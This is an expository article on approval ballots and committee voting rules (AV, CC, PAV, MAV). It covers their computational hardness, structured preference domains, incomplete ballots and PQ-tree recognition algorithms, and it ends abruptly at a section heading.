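# Restricted domains of approval preferences and the problem of incomplete voter information

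## What are approval ballots, and why is it hard to choose a committee from them?

On an approval ballot, a voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them. Approval-based committee voting uses these ballots to choose several winners at once, such as the members of a steering committee or parliament, a selection of films or search results, or the computers that validate a blockchain. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has many rules for this task, but for most of the attractive ones nobody knows a fast way to find the winning committee in every case. The difficulty often disappears when the ballots follow a pattern, for example when the candidates can be arranged on a line so that each voter approves a consecutive stretch of them. All sets of ballots with a given pattern form a restricted domain. If some voters haven't judged every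 candidate, it may be unclear whether their ballots fit the pattern.

### The approval matrix

An election has a set of *m* candidates, a set of *n* voters and a number *k*, the size of the committee. Voter *i*'s ballot is the set *A<sub>i</sub>* of candidates that *i* approves. Economists call such preferences dichotomous: the voter likes all approved candidates equally, likes all the others equally, and prefers any candidate of the first kind to any of the second. All the ballots together make up a profile, which fits into a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per voter. (Many papers swap rows and columns.) Here three voters approve a and b, and two approve only c:

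| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Approval ballots are much easier to fill in than full rankings, but they record less information. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, point out that voters cannot indicate that two candidates would work well together, and that not approving a candidate may mean either indifference or opposition.

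### One winner is easy

When voters rank the candidates, even choosing a single winner can be difficult. Suppose three voters rank three candidates a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b. Two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, describe such cycles as the primary source of paradoxes in voting.

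Majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are dichotomous. Voters who approve both of two candidates x and y, or neither, have no preference between them, so x beats y exactly when more voters approve x but not y than approve y but not x. Adding the voters who approve both to each side shows that this happens exactly when x has more approvals than y. The majority relation ranks candidates by number of approvals and therefore cannot contain a cycle. The economist Ken-ichi Inada observed in 1964 that majority voting produces no cycles on such preferences. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, recover his observation by this kind of counting.

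Approval voting, which elects the candidate with the most approvals, thus finds a Condorcet candidate, meaning one that no rival beats head to head. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, proved that no other single-ballot system without rankings does so reliably. Plurality voting, for instance, can fail when there are 21 voters, of whom one approves only a, ten approve only b, and ten approve a and c. Candidate a has 11 approvals and each rival has 10. But if each voter may name only one candidate, and two of the last ten name c, then b beats a by 10 votes to 9. Brams and Fishburn also showed that approval voting is strategyproof for voters with dichotomous preferences, meaning they never gain by misreporting them.

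Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about lotteries. Drawing at random among the most-approved outcomes is efficient and strategyproof, and it treats all voters and all outcomes alike. But no lottery rule can have all these properties and also give each of the *n* voters an acceptable outcome with probability at least 1/*n*. Giving minorities a share of the result also makes it hard to choose a committee.

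### Four ways to score a committee

The obvious extension to *k* seats is to take the *k* candidates with the most approvals. In the matrix above, with *k* = 2, that gives both seats to a and b, and the two voters who like only c get nothing. The Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a family of rules in 1895 that covers this choice and its alternatives. A Thiele rule has a fixed sequence of weights w<sub>1</sub> ≥ w<sub>2</sub> ≥ w<sub>3</sub> ≥ …, none of them negative. A voter's first approved committee member adds w<sub>1</sub> to the committee's score, the second adds w<sub>2</sub>, and so on:

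score(W) = Σ<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>|W ∩ A<sub>i</sub>|</sub> )

The committee W of size *k* with the highest score wins. Three choices of weights matter most:

- Approval voting (AV) has weights 1, 1, 1, …, so the score is the total number of approvals.
- Chamberlin–Courant (CC) has weights 1, 0, 0, …, so the score is the number of voters with at least one approved member.
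- Proportional approval voting (PAV) has weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so each further approved member still helps a voter, but by less.

The fourth rule, minimax approval voting (MAV), is not a Thiele rule. It treats a ballot as the exact committee the voter wants. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates on which they disagree,

d(A<sub>i</sub>, W) = |A<sub>i</sub> \ W| + |W \ A<sub>i</sub>|,

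and MAV chooses the committee whose largest distance to any single ballot is smallest. (Minimising the sum of the distances instead would give AV again, because each distance equals |A<sub>i</sub>| + *k* − 2|W ∩ A<sub>i</sub>|.) The focus on the worst-off voter can have odd effects. Lackner and Skowron take 99 voters who approve only a, one voter who approves b and c, and a single seat. Electing a leaves the lone voter at distance 3, while electing b leaves nobody further away than 2, so b or c wins under MAV.

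The small election above shows how the rules differ. The table gives its scores for *k* = 2, and then the scores when five voters instead of three approve a and b. The higher score wins under AV, PAV and CC, while the lower score wins under MAV.

| Voters | Committee | AV | PAV | CC | MAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for {a, b}, 2 for {c} | {a, b} | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| | {a, c} or {b, c} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
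| 5 for {a, b}, 2 for {c} | {a, b} | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3 |
| | {a, c} or {b, c} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

With three voters against two, PAV and CC give c a seat, but AV does not. With five against two, {a, b} wins under PAV as well. If *p* voters approve {a, b} and *q* approve {c}, the PAV scores of {a, b} and {a, c} are 1.5*p* and *p* + *q*, so the larger group takes both seats once it has more than twice as many voters as the smaller one. Under AV, a bare majority is enough. Under CC and MAV, c gets a seat as long as one voter approves it, however large the majority for {a, b}.

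PAV balances the two extremes, but it is not strategyproof. Suppose three voters approve only a, one approves a and b, and one approves only c, with two seats and ties broken alphabetically. With honest ballots, {a, c} beats {a, b} by 5 to 4.5. If the voter who approves a and b reports only b, the two committees tie at 4 and {a, b} wins the tie-break. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014) proved in *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* that PAV is open to such manipulation even when all preferences are dichotomous.

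### Why the best committee is hard to find

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people out of 100, but the number of possible committees doesn't by itself make a rule hard to compute. A computer can find the winning committee under AV by counting approvals and sorting the candidates, because each candidate adds the same amount to the AV score whoever else is on the committee. Under PAV and CC, the amount a candidate adds depends on the other members.

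Because of this, filling the seats one at a time can miss the committee with the highest PAV score, as in an example from Lackner and Skowron. Three voters approve {a, b}, six {a, d}, four {b}, five {c} and five {c, d}, and *k* = 2. Candidate d has the most approvals, 11, and so takes the first seat. The best addition is then c, which gives a PAV score of 18.5, but {a, c} scores 19.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether some committee has a PAV score of at least *s* is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the score of any committee it is given. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found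 a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

Aziz and colleagues proved that finding the best PAV committee is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for over a decade. They started from Independent Set, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a network of points and links contains *t* points with no link between any two of them. Their construction turns each point into a candidate and each link into a voter who approves its two endpoints. Let Δ, which must be at least 2, be the largest number of links at any point. Where a point has fewer than Δ links, extra voters each approve that point and a dummy candidate of their own, so that every point has exactly Δ approvals and every dummy has one. The PAV score of a committee of size *t* is then at most Δ*t*, and it reaches Δ*t* only if every member is a point and no voter approves two members, which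 means that no link joins two chosen points. A fast method for finding the best PAV committee would therefore also solve Independent Set quickly.

For a chain x–y–z, Δ is 2 and the voters approve {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, dummy 1} and {z, dummy 2}. The committee {x, z} scores the full 4, while {x, y} scores 3.5 because the first voter's second approved member adds only half a point.

Every voter in this construction approves exactly two candidates, so the problem stays hard even when ballots are short. When no candidate has more than two approvers, however, *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* (Lassota, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness argument needs only that a second approved member is worth less than the first, so it covers CC too. Hardness for CC also follows more directly from Max *k*-Coverage, a classic NP-hard problem. If each candidate is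 treated as the set of their approvers, the task is to choose *k* sets that together cover as many voters as possible. In *Finding a Collective Set of Items* (2014), Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang proved hardness for every non-increasing sequence of weights that is not constant. That leaves AV as the only Thiele rule with a polynomial-time algorithm for all profiles, unless every NP problem has one. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2007 that MAV is also NP-hard.

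### Ways around the hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs. Lackner and Skowron warn against rejecting a rule because its result is NP-hard to compute, since general-purpose optimisation software solves many hard instances in practice. Still, no known algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer in reasonable time for every large election.

Some hard problems can still be solved efficiently when a particular quantity is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a quantity *p* if an algorithm solves it in time f(*p*) times a polynomial in the input size. The function f may grow very fast, but it depends only on *p*, so the algorithm can be practical when *p* is small. Thiele rules are FPT for the number of voters, which helps when a small group votes on many options. MAV is FPT for the largest distance between the best committee and any ballot.

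Committee size would be the most useful parameter. Trying all committees takes roughly *m*<sup>k</sup> steps, or 10<sup>30</sup> for 1,000 candidates and 10 seats, whereas an FPT algorithm with f(*k*) = 2<sup>k</sup> and a linear dependence on *m* would need about a million. But the construction of Aziz and colleagues also shows that PAV is W[1]-hard for committee size, so no FPT algorithm exists for this parameter unless FPT = W[1].

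Another option is to settle for a good committee instead of the best one. Under any Thiele rule, filling seats one at a time always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. For CC, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably higher share unless P = NP. This follows from the limit of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) for Max *k*-Coverage, which *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) cites. For PAV, a more sophisticated algorithm guarantees about 80%. But a high score is not enough in an election if the committee has the wrong members. In the example where d took the first seat, the committee filled seat by seat has 97% of the best score, yet one of its two members is wrong.

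Restricting the profiles avoids that compromise because the winner is still exact. *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences* (Elkind and Lackner, 2015) identifies patterns in approval ballots that make PAV and MAV easy to compute.

### Ballots with gaps

All of this assumes that the matrix is full. In an incomplete profile some entries are unknown, written "?". A question mark is not a third, lukewarm opinion. The voter either approves the candidate or does not, and the profile just lacks the answer. Take two candidates and three voters:

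| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | ? |
| b | ? | 0 | 1 |

A completion is a full profile that results from replacing every "?" with 0 or 1. Two unknown entries allow four completions:

| v3 on a | v1 on b | Approvals of a | Approvals of b | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | a |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | a |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | a |

A statement is possibly true if it holds in at least one completion, and necessarily true if it holds in all of them. If a tie for first place counts as a win, candidate a necessarily wins the single seat under approval voting, and candidate b possibly wins. If v1 now rejects b, then b can no longer win, and there is no need to ask v3 anything more. Lackner and Skowron describe this practical use, where one can stop collecting ballots once the undecided voters can no longer change the result. The study of possible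 winners goes back to Konczak and Lang in 2005.

"Possibly" and "necessarily" also apply to patterns in the ballots. A profile is a partition profile if the candidates fall into disjoint groups and every voter approves exactly one whole group. The first completion in the table is a partition profile, with a and b each forming a group of one. The other three are not, because some voter approves both candidates while v2 approves only a. So the incomplete profile is possibly, but not necessarily, a partition profile.

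Going through the completions one by one works only for tiny examples, because *u* unknown entries allow 2<sup>u</sup> of them, more than a million for *u* = 20. Gaps therefore add a second source of difficulty to the first. Even under AV, where each completion takes only counting, a direct check of what is possible or necessary can run through an astronomical number of cases. (Richer models of missing information, which also record part of what a voter thinks about the unjudged candidates, rule some completions out.)

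## What kinds of structure can approval ballots have?

Economists first looked for structure in rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, as tax rates can be from low to high, so that every voter likes candidates less and less as one moves away from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur with such rankings. Rankings are single-crossing if the voters can be placed on a line so that, for any two candidates a and b, all voters who prefer a are on one side and all who prefer b are on the other. Rankings are one-dimensional Euclidean if voters and candidates can be placed on the same line so that each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. Euclidean rankings are always both single-peaked and single-crossing.

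An approval ballot has only two levels, so it shows no peak. Elkind and Lackner adapted the structures used for rankings in two ways. They put candidates or voters in a line and required the approvals to be consistent with that order. They also treated each ballot as a ranking with missing details and asked whether the ballots could have come from structured rankings. This gave them thirteen domains, some of which are the same.

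### Candidates or voters in a line

A profile has the candidate interval property (CI) if one can order the candidates so that every voter approves a consecutive stretch of them. With the rows in the right order, the 1s in each column then form an unbroken block. Suppose four people vote on a tax rate:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
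| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) explained this pattern by supposing that one issue dominates the election and each voter approves the candidates within their range of comfort on that issue. They cautioned that many elections depend on several issues, and that even a society with a single issue has some mavericks who don't fit the pattern. *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) justifies CI on the grounds that people tend to approve similar options.

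CI is a property of a whole profile. Two ballots always satisfy it, because one can list the candidates that only the first voter approves, then the shared ones, then those that only the second voter approves, and finally the rest. Three ballots can violate it, as {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} do, because every two of a, b and c would have to be neighbours, which is impossible on a line.

The voter interval property (VI) swaps the roles. One must be able to order the voters so that each candidate's approvers stand next to each other, which puts the 1s of each row in a block. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, describe an example about government spending, where people accept or reject statements. Accepting a statement corresponds to approving a candidate. Five people stand in order from left to right:

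| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in government spending is acceptable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence spending should rise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If such growth is acceptable, defence spending should rise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under voter interval (VI) preferences, each candidate's supporters have similar views, but the candidates need not resemble each other. For example, a centrist and a single-issue campaigner can each have supporters who are consecutive in the voter ordering.

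Two narrower domains require every stretch to touch an end of the line. Under the candidate extremal interval property (CEI), each voter approves the candidates from one end up to some point. In the tax example, each voter would name only one limit, either "no higher than" or "no lower than". Voter v2 breaks this pattern by rejecting both 10% and 40%, but if v2 also approved 10%, the profile would be CEI. Under the voter extremal interval property (VEI), each candidate's supporters are the voters from one end of the line of voters up to some point. The third statement on spending breaks this pattern because person 5 does not accept it. If person 5 did, the three rows would be VEI.

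That small change affects majority decisions. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that, under VEI with an odd number of voters, a majority accepts exactly the statements that the middle voter accepts. This is because each statement's supporters start at one end of the line, so they form a majority if and only if they include the middle voter. Under VI, a majority must still include the middle voter, but a minority can too. In the table, the middle voter, person 3, accepts all three statements, while a majority accepts only the first two.

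The single-sided version (SVEI) is stricter again: every candidate's approvers must come first in the same order of voters.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Restricted Domains of Dichotomous Preferences with Possibly Incomplete Information* (Terzopoulou, Karpov and Obraztsova, 2021) introduced this domain, with the candidates of one party as its example. Voters are ordered from the party's most loyal supporter to its fiercest opponent, and a convincing candidate wins approval from voters further along this order than a weak one does. Choosing a committee is trivial in this domain because each voter's ballot contains the next voter's, so a voter who approves *j* candidates approves the *j* most popular. The *k* most popular candidates therefore give every voter as many approved members as any committee of size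 *k* could. That committee wins under AV, PAV, CC and MAV, although others may tie with it under some of these rules.

In a partition profile (PART), the candidates are divided into groups, each voter approves exactly one whole group, and every group is approved by at least one voter. The definition does not require placing candidates or voters on a line. Such profiles can arise when each voter approves all of one party's candidates and no others. Profiles where each voter approves a single candidate also qualify, provided every candidate is approved by at least one voter. A partition profile with exactly two groups is a 2-partition, like the earlier example in which three voters approve a and b and two approve only c.

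### Positions and distances

Approvals can also depend on distance. In the dichotomous Euclidean domain (DE), one can give each voter *i* a position x<sub>i</sub> and a radius r<sub>i</sub>, and each candidate *c* a position y<sub>c</sub>, so that

*i* approves *c* exactly when |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>c</sub>| ≤ r<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose villagers along a road vote on sites for a clinic, and each approves the sites within the distance they are willing to travel. In the uniform version (DUE), this distance is the same radius *r* for every villager.

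With a uniform radius, a villager approves a site exactly when the two are within that radius of each other, so voters and candidates are interchangeable. The sites that a villager approves are consecutive along the road, and so are the villagers who approve a given site. Every DUE profile is therefore both CI and VI.

Dietrich and List pointed out that VI can also be read spatially, with a radius for each candidate instead of each voter. A well-known candidate attracts voters from far away, and an obscure one only those nearby. In CI the radius can vary between voters, in VI it can vary between candidates, and in DUE it is the same for everyone.

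### Rankings that could lie behind the ballots

The other way to define structure starts from rankings. A ranking agrees with a ballot if it puts every approved candidate above every disapproved one. A profile is possibly single-peaked if one can choose a ranking for each voter that agrees with their ballot, so that the rankings together are single-peaked. Possibly Euclidean and possibly single-crossing (PSC) profiles are defined the same way, with "single-peaked" replaced by "Euclidean" or "single-crossing".

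The word "possibly" is needed because older ways to allow ties in single-peaked preferences, listed by Elkind and colleagues, suit approval ballots badly. Black's definition permits no tie at the top and lets a voter tie at most two other candidates, so it allows only ballots with one approved candidate and at most two disapproved ones. Strict single-plateaued preferences permit ties only among the favourites, so a voter could approve many candidates but disapprove only one.

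For approval ballots, the candidate interval (CI), dichotomous Euclidean (DE), possibly single-peaked and possibly Euclidean domains are the same. Elkind and Lackner proved this with a cycle of four implications.

- *From possibly Euclidean to possibly single-peaked.* If rankings by distance agree with the ballots, order the candidates by position. Moving away from a voter's favourite in either direction only increases the distance, so the rankings are single-peaked.
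- *From possibly single-peaked to CI.* Suppose a voter approves x and z but not y, which lies between them. The voter's ranking then puts y below both x and z. That is a valley, and a single-peaked ranking has none. So each voter approves everything between any two approved candidates.
- *From CI to DE.* Put the candidates at positions 1, 2, …, *m* in their CI order. A voter who approves candidates *p* to *q* stands at (*p* + *q*)/2 with radius (*q* − *p*)/2. A voter who approves nobody stands far away from all of them.
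- *From DE to possibly Euclidean.* Let each voter rank the candidates by distance. The approved ones lie within the radius and the others outside it, so the ranking agrees with the ballot. If two candidates are equally far away, a tiny shift of the positions breaks the tie without putting a disapproved candidate ahead of an approved one.

In the tax example, v2 approves the second and third rates, which gives position 2.5 and radius 0.5.

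Single-peaked and Euclidean preferences are equivalent for approval ballots but not for full rankings. Single-peaked rankings need not be Euclidean, because Euclidean rankings must also be single-crossing. Approval ballots contain too little information to show this difference.

The possibly single-crossing (PSC) domain does not collapse in this way. Ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are neither CI nor VI, yet the rankings a–b–c, c–a–b and c–b–a agree with them and are single-crossing. From the first voter to the third, each pair of candidates changes order at most once, since c overtakes a and b after the first voter and b overtakes a after the second. *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (2023) describes PSC as the most general of Elkind and Lackner's domains.

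Equivalently, in terms of the ballots alone, a profile is PSC exactly when the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of candidates a and b, all voters who approve a but not b come before all who approve b but not a, or the reverse. Voters who approve both or neither can stand anywhere. Although this domain is wide, it excludes some elections with three voters. One example has, for each voter, a candidate whom only that voter approves and another whom only the other two approve. In any order, the middle voter approves only the first of their two candidates, while the voters on either side approve only the second, so the condition fails for that pair.

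If the voters who treat a and b alike must stand between the two camps, the profile is weakly single-crossing (WSC). This sounds like a small change, but it leaves almost nothing. Let *u* be the first ballot in the line and *w* the last. If both of these voters treat two candidates alike, so does everyone between them, and every voter must therefore accept or reject *u* ∩ *w*, the rest of *u* and the rest of *w* as blocks. Elkind and Lackner show that the profile then has at most three different kinds of ballot: *u*, *w*, and either their intersection or their union. (Approving everyone and approving no one count as the same kind, since neither expresses a preference.)

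### Which domains contain which

The narrow domains CEI, VEI and PART are all contained in DUE. For CEI, the candidates are at 1, 2, …, *m* and the approval radius *r* is *m*. A voter who approves the first *j* candidates is at *j* − *m*, which is exactly *m* from candidate *j* and *m* + 1 from the next one. A voter who approves candidates *j* through *m* is at *j* + *m*. The same construction with voters and candidates exchanged works for VEI. For PART, each group of candidates shares one point with the voters who approve it, and the groups are more than *r* apart.

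Both CI and VI are contained in PSC. For CI, this follows from the circle of proofs, because rankings by distance are single-crossing. For VI, a voter who approves b but not a cannot stand between two voters who approve a but not b, because a's approvers would then not be consecutive.

| Narrower domain | Wider domain | Ballots only in the wider one |
|---|---|---|
| 2-partition | PART | {a}, {b}, {c} |
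| 2-partition | CEI, VEI and WSC | {a, b}, {b, c} |
| SVEI | CEI and VEI | {a}, {b} |
| PART, CEI, VEI and WSC | DUE | {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b} |
| DUE | CI and VI | {b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c, d}, {c} |
| CI and VI | PSC | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |

Neither CI nor VI contains the other. The ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} are VI, since all three voters approve a and only one approves each other candidate. They are not CI, because a would have to be next to b, c and d, but a candidate can have at most two neighbours in an ordering. The ballots {a, b, c}, {a}, {b} and {c} are CI in alphabetical order, but not VI, because the voter who approves all three candidates would have to be next to each of the other three voters.

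A profile can also be CI and VI without being DUE. Here the 1s are consecutive in both directions:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose every voter had the same radius *r*. Since v2 approves a, b and c, and v3 approves b, c and d, the candidates must lie in the order a, b, c, d or a, c, b, d, up to reversal. In the order a, b, c, d, voter v2 approves both a and c, so a and c are at most 2*r* apart. But v1 approves only b, which lies between a and c, so v1 also lies between them and is more than *r* from each. Then a and c are more than 2*r* apart, a contradiction. In the order a, c, b, d, voter v4 leads to the same contradiction. So even if the candidates and the voters can each be ordered so that the ballots form intervals, the electorate may not fit a model where all voters have the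 same radius.

### Mirror images that are not equally easy

Swapping the rows and columns of a ballot matrix turns CI into VI and CEI into VEI. For example, the matrix for the ballots {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} is the transpose of the matrix for {a, b, c}, {a}, {b}, {c}. The swap leaves DUE, PART and SVEI unchanged. This holds for DUE because distance is symmetric, and for SVEI because the groups of approvers are nested exactly when the ballots are.

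Terzopoulou and colleagues state all their results for orders of voters and note that each one translates directly into a result for orders of candidates. This translation works as long as the question is only about the matrix, such as whether it has a given pattern.

An election, however, treats voters and candidates differently, because it chooses *k* candidates and adds up the satisfaction of all voters. The usual way to compute a Thiele rule is to write the election as a system of linear constraints, with one constraint per voter that counts the elected candidates on that voter's ballot. One more constraint fixes the total number elected at *k*. It counts every candidate, so it has the same form as the constraint for an extra voter who approves everyone.

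Adding a voter who approves every candidate never breaks CI, because the whole line of candidates is itself a consecutive stretch, but it can break VI. For example, the ballots {a}, {b}, {c} are VI, but adding the ballot {a, b, c} makes the profile CI and not VI. The constraints then lose the blocks of 1s that guarantee that standard software finds a whole-number solution quickly.

Dominik Peters used this guarantee in 2018 to compute all Thiele rules in polynomial time under CI, and observed that the guarantee fails for VI. Whether these rules could also be computed in polynomial time under VI remained open until *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (Manurangsi and Sornat, 2026) gave an algorithm that uses a different method.

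### The same domains under other names

Several of these patterns had appeared before 2015, mostly in work on other problems. List studied groups that must agree on logically connected statements. For example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which requires both that the defendant did a certain thing and that the contract forbade it. One judge accepts both conditions, and each of the other two accepts a different one. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion. List's remedy, which also appeared as an article in 2003, was a condition he called unidimensional alignment, which is VEI applied to every statement and its negation. Under this condition, if each judge is consistent and their number is odd, the majority's judgments match those of the middle judge and so are consistent too.

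Dietrich and List added weaker conditions with the same effect. Their "single-plateaued" profiles are CI and their "unidimensionally ordered" profiles are VI. They found that CI, VI and VEI coincide when everyone accepts exactly one statement from each pair of a statement and its negation. All accepted sets then have the same size, so under CI they are intervals of equal length, and ordering people by where their intervals begin gives VI. The people who reject a statement are those who accept its negation, so they also form an interval, which gives VEI. VEI in turn implies CI. Candidates on an approval ballot are not paired in this way, and voters can approve as many or as few as they like, so the three domains differ.

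For votes on several yes-or-no issues, Laffond and Lainé call opinions "single-switch" if one can reorder the issues, and reverse the wording of some, so that every voter supports the issues from one end up to some point. This is CEI with the added freedom to reword issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) show in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that if all voters give the issues the same weights and their opinions are single-switch, the package that follows the majority on each issue never loses a vote against another package. Without the single-switch condition, it can lose.

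As far as they knew, Faliszewski and colleagues were the first to study elections with CI ballots, which they called single-peaked. They also noticed that CI and DE are equivalent. They studied how NP-hardness can protect an election from someone who wants to rig it, for example by adding or removing candidates, and found that much of this protection disappears under CI.

### When the ballots fix the order

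A profile can fit a pattern in more than one way. For example, the ballots {a}, {b}, {c} are CI in every order of the candidates and VI in every order of the voters. So even when ballots are CI or VI, they often don't determine the candidates' or voters' positions.

By contrast, for the extremal domain VEI, Elkind and Lackner showed that if all ballots differ, only one order of the voters works, apart from its reverse. If there were another, some three voters would appear as *i*, *j*, *h* in one order, while *i* would be between *j* and *h* in the other. Of any three voters in a VEI order, a candidate cannot be approved by only the middle one or by only the outer two. Applying this to both orders rules out every candidate that only one of *i* and *j* approves, so these two voters would have identical ballots, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for CEI if no two candidates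 have the same approvers.

VEI ballots therefore show where people stand relative to each other, but not which end is left. Under CI, someone has to supply the order or choose one. Faliszewski and colleagues assumed that the candidates' positions are public knowledge, and warned that in some election-rigging problems, the choice between valid orders may affect the problem and its difficulty.

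## How can one tell whether a fully known set of ballots is structured?

Algorithms that exploit a structure usually need the order of the candidates or voters as input, so, as Elkind and colleagues point out, someone has to find that order first. Trying every order is impractical, because even 20 candidates have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. But for every domain in the previous section, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a complete profile belongs to it, and in linear time for several of them. When a profile does not belong, it can often produce a short proof.

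### Building the order ballot by ballot

A matrix of 0s and 1s has the consecutive ones property if one can reorder its rows so that the 1s in every column form an unbroken block. With one row per candidate and one column per voter, this is the candidate interval property (CI). The problem of testing for it is older than its use in voting, and also arises in archaeology and, as Meidanis, Porto and Telles (1998) note, in molecular biology. *Linear Algorithms to Recognize Interval Graphs* (Booth and Lueker, 1975) gave a test whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the input. A journal version, *Testing for the consecutive ones property, interval graphs, and graph planarity*, followed in 1976.

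Their test processes one ballot at a time and uses a PQ-tree to store compactly all the candidate orders that fit the ballots processed so far. The leaves of the tree are the candidates, and its inner nodes are of two kinds. The children of a P-node can be put in any order, while the children of a Q-node have a fixed order that can only be reversed. Reading the leaves from left to right gives one valid order, and the permitted rearrangements give all the others.

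Take five candidates and four voters:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tree starts as a single P-node that allows everything, and each ballot removes the orders that would split it:

| Ballot | Tree afterwards | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | P(a, b, c, d, e) | 120 |
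| v1: {a, c} | P(P(a, c), b, d, e) | 48 |
| v2: {c, e} | P(Q(a, c, e), b, d) | 12 |
| v3: {b, d} | P(Q(a, c, e), P(b, d)) | 8 |
| v4: {b, e} | Q(a, c, e, b, d) | 2 |

The profile is CI, and only a–c–e–b–d and its reverse show it.

To update the tree for a ballot, the algorithm marks the approved leaves and works upwards. A node is full if the voter approves every candidate below it, and partial if the voter approves only some of them. Approved and disapproved candidates can be adjacent only at the two ends of the approved block, so at most two partial nodes can have no partial child. If there are more, the ballot doesn't fit and the algorithm rejects the profile. Otherwise it moves the approved children of each partial node to the side facing the block and joins the pieces in a Q-node. For v4's ballot, both Q(a, c, e) and P(b, d) are partial, so e and b must be adjacent, which fixes the whole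 order.

Booth and Lueker show that an update never adds an order and never removes one that keeps the new ballot's approved candidates together. The final tree therefore represents exactly the valid orders.

The algorithm is fast because it looks only at the relevant part of the tree. For interval graphs, the application named in the 1975 paper's title, one update takes time proportional to the size of the set plus the number of Q-nodes it destroys. The algorithm creates few Q-nodes in total, so it can't destroy many. General matrices need a more careful search for the two ends of the block, but the bound is still linear.

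### Four domains, one test

Elkind and Lackner observed that the same test recognises four domains in O(*mn*) time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times the number of matrix entries. Only the input changes:

| Domain | What to put in order | Sets that must stay together |
|---|---|---|
| CI | candidates | each voter's approved candidates |
| CEI | candidates | each voter's approved candidates, and each voter's disapproved candidates |
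| VI | voters | each candidate's approvers |
| VEI | voters | each candidate's approvers, and each candidate's non-approvers |

The extra sets for the extremal domains work because a stretch touches an end of the line exactly when the rest of the line is also unbroken. In the example, v2 rejects a, b and d, which lie on both sides of the approved pair in the order a–c–e–b–d. The profile is CI but not CEI.

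The CI test also recognizes the dichotomous Euclidean, possibly single-peaked and possibly Euclidean domains, since these are the same as CI. Comparing ballots is enough to recognize partition profiles (PART). Elkind and Lackner cite polynomial-time algorithms for the uniform Euclidean and weakly single-crossing domains. Only the possibly single-crossing domain remains open in their table.

The PQ-tree method runs in linear time but is not easy to program. The original update uses nine templates, and Hsu (2001), in *PC-Trees vs. PQ-Trees*, calls it rather complicated. Baharav and colleagues say that most available implementations of consecutive-ones tests fail on at least some edge cases. A wrong "yes" is easy to catch by checking the order returned with it, but a plain PQ-tree returns nothing that can be used to check a "no".

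### A simpler test for extremal intervals

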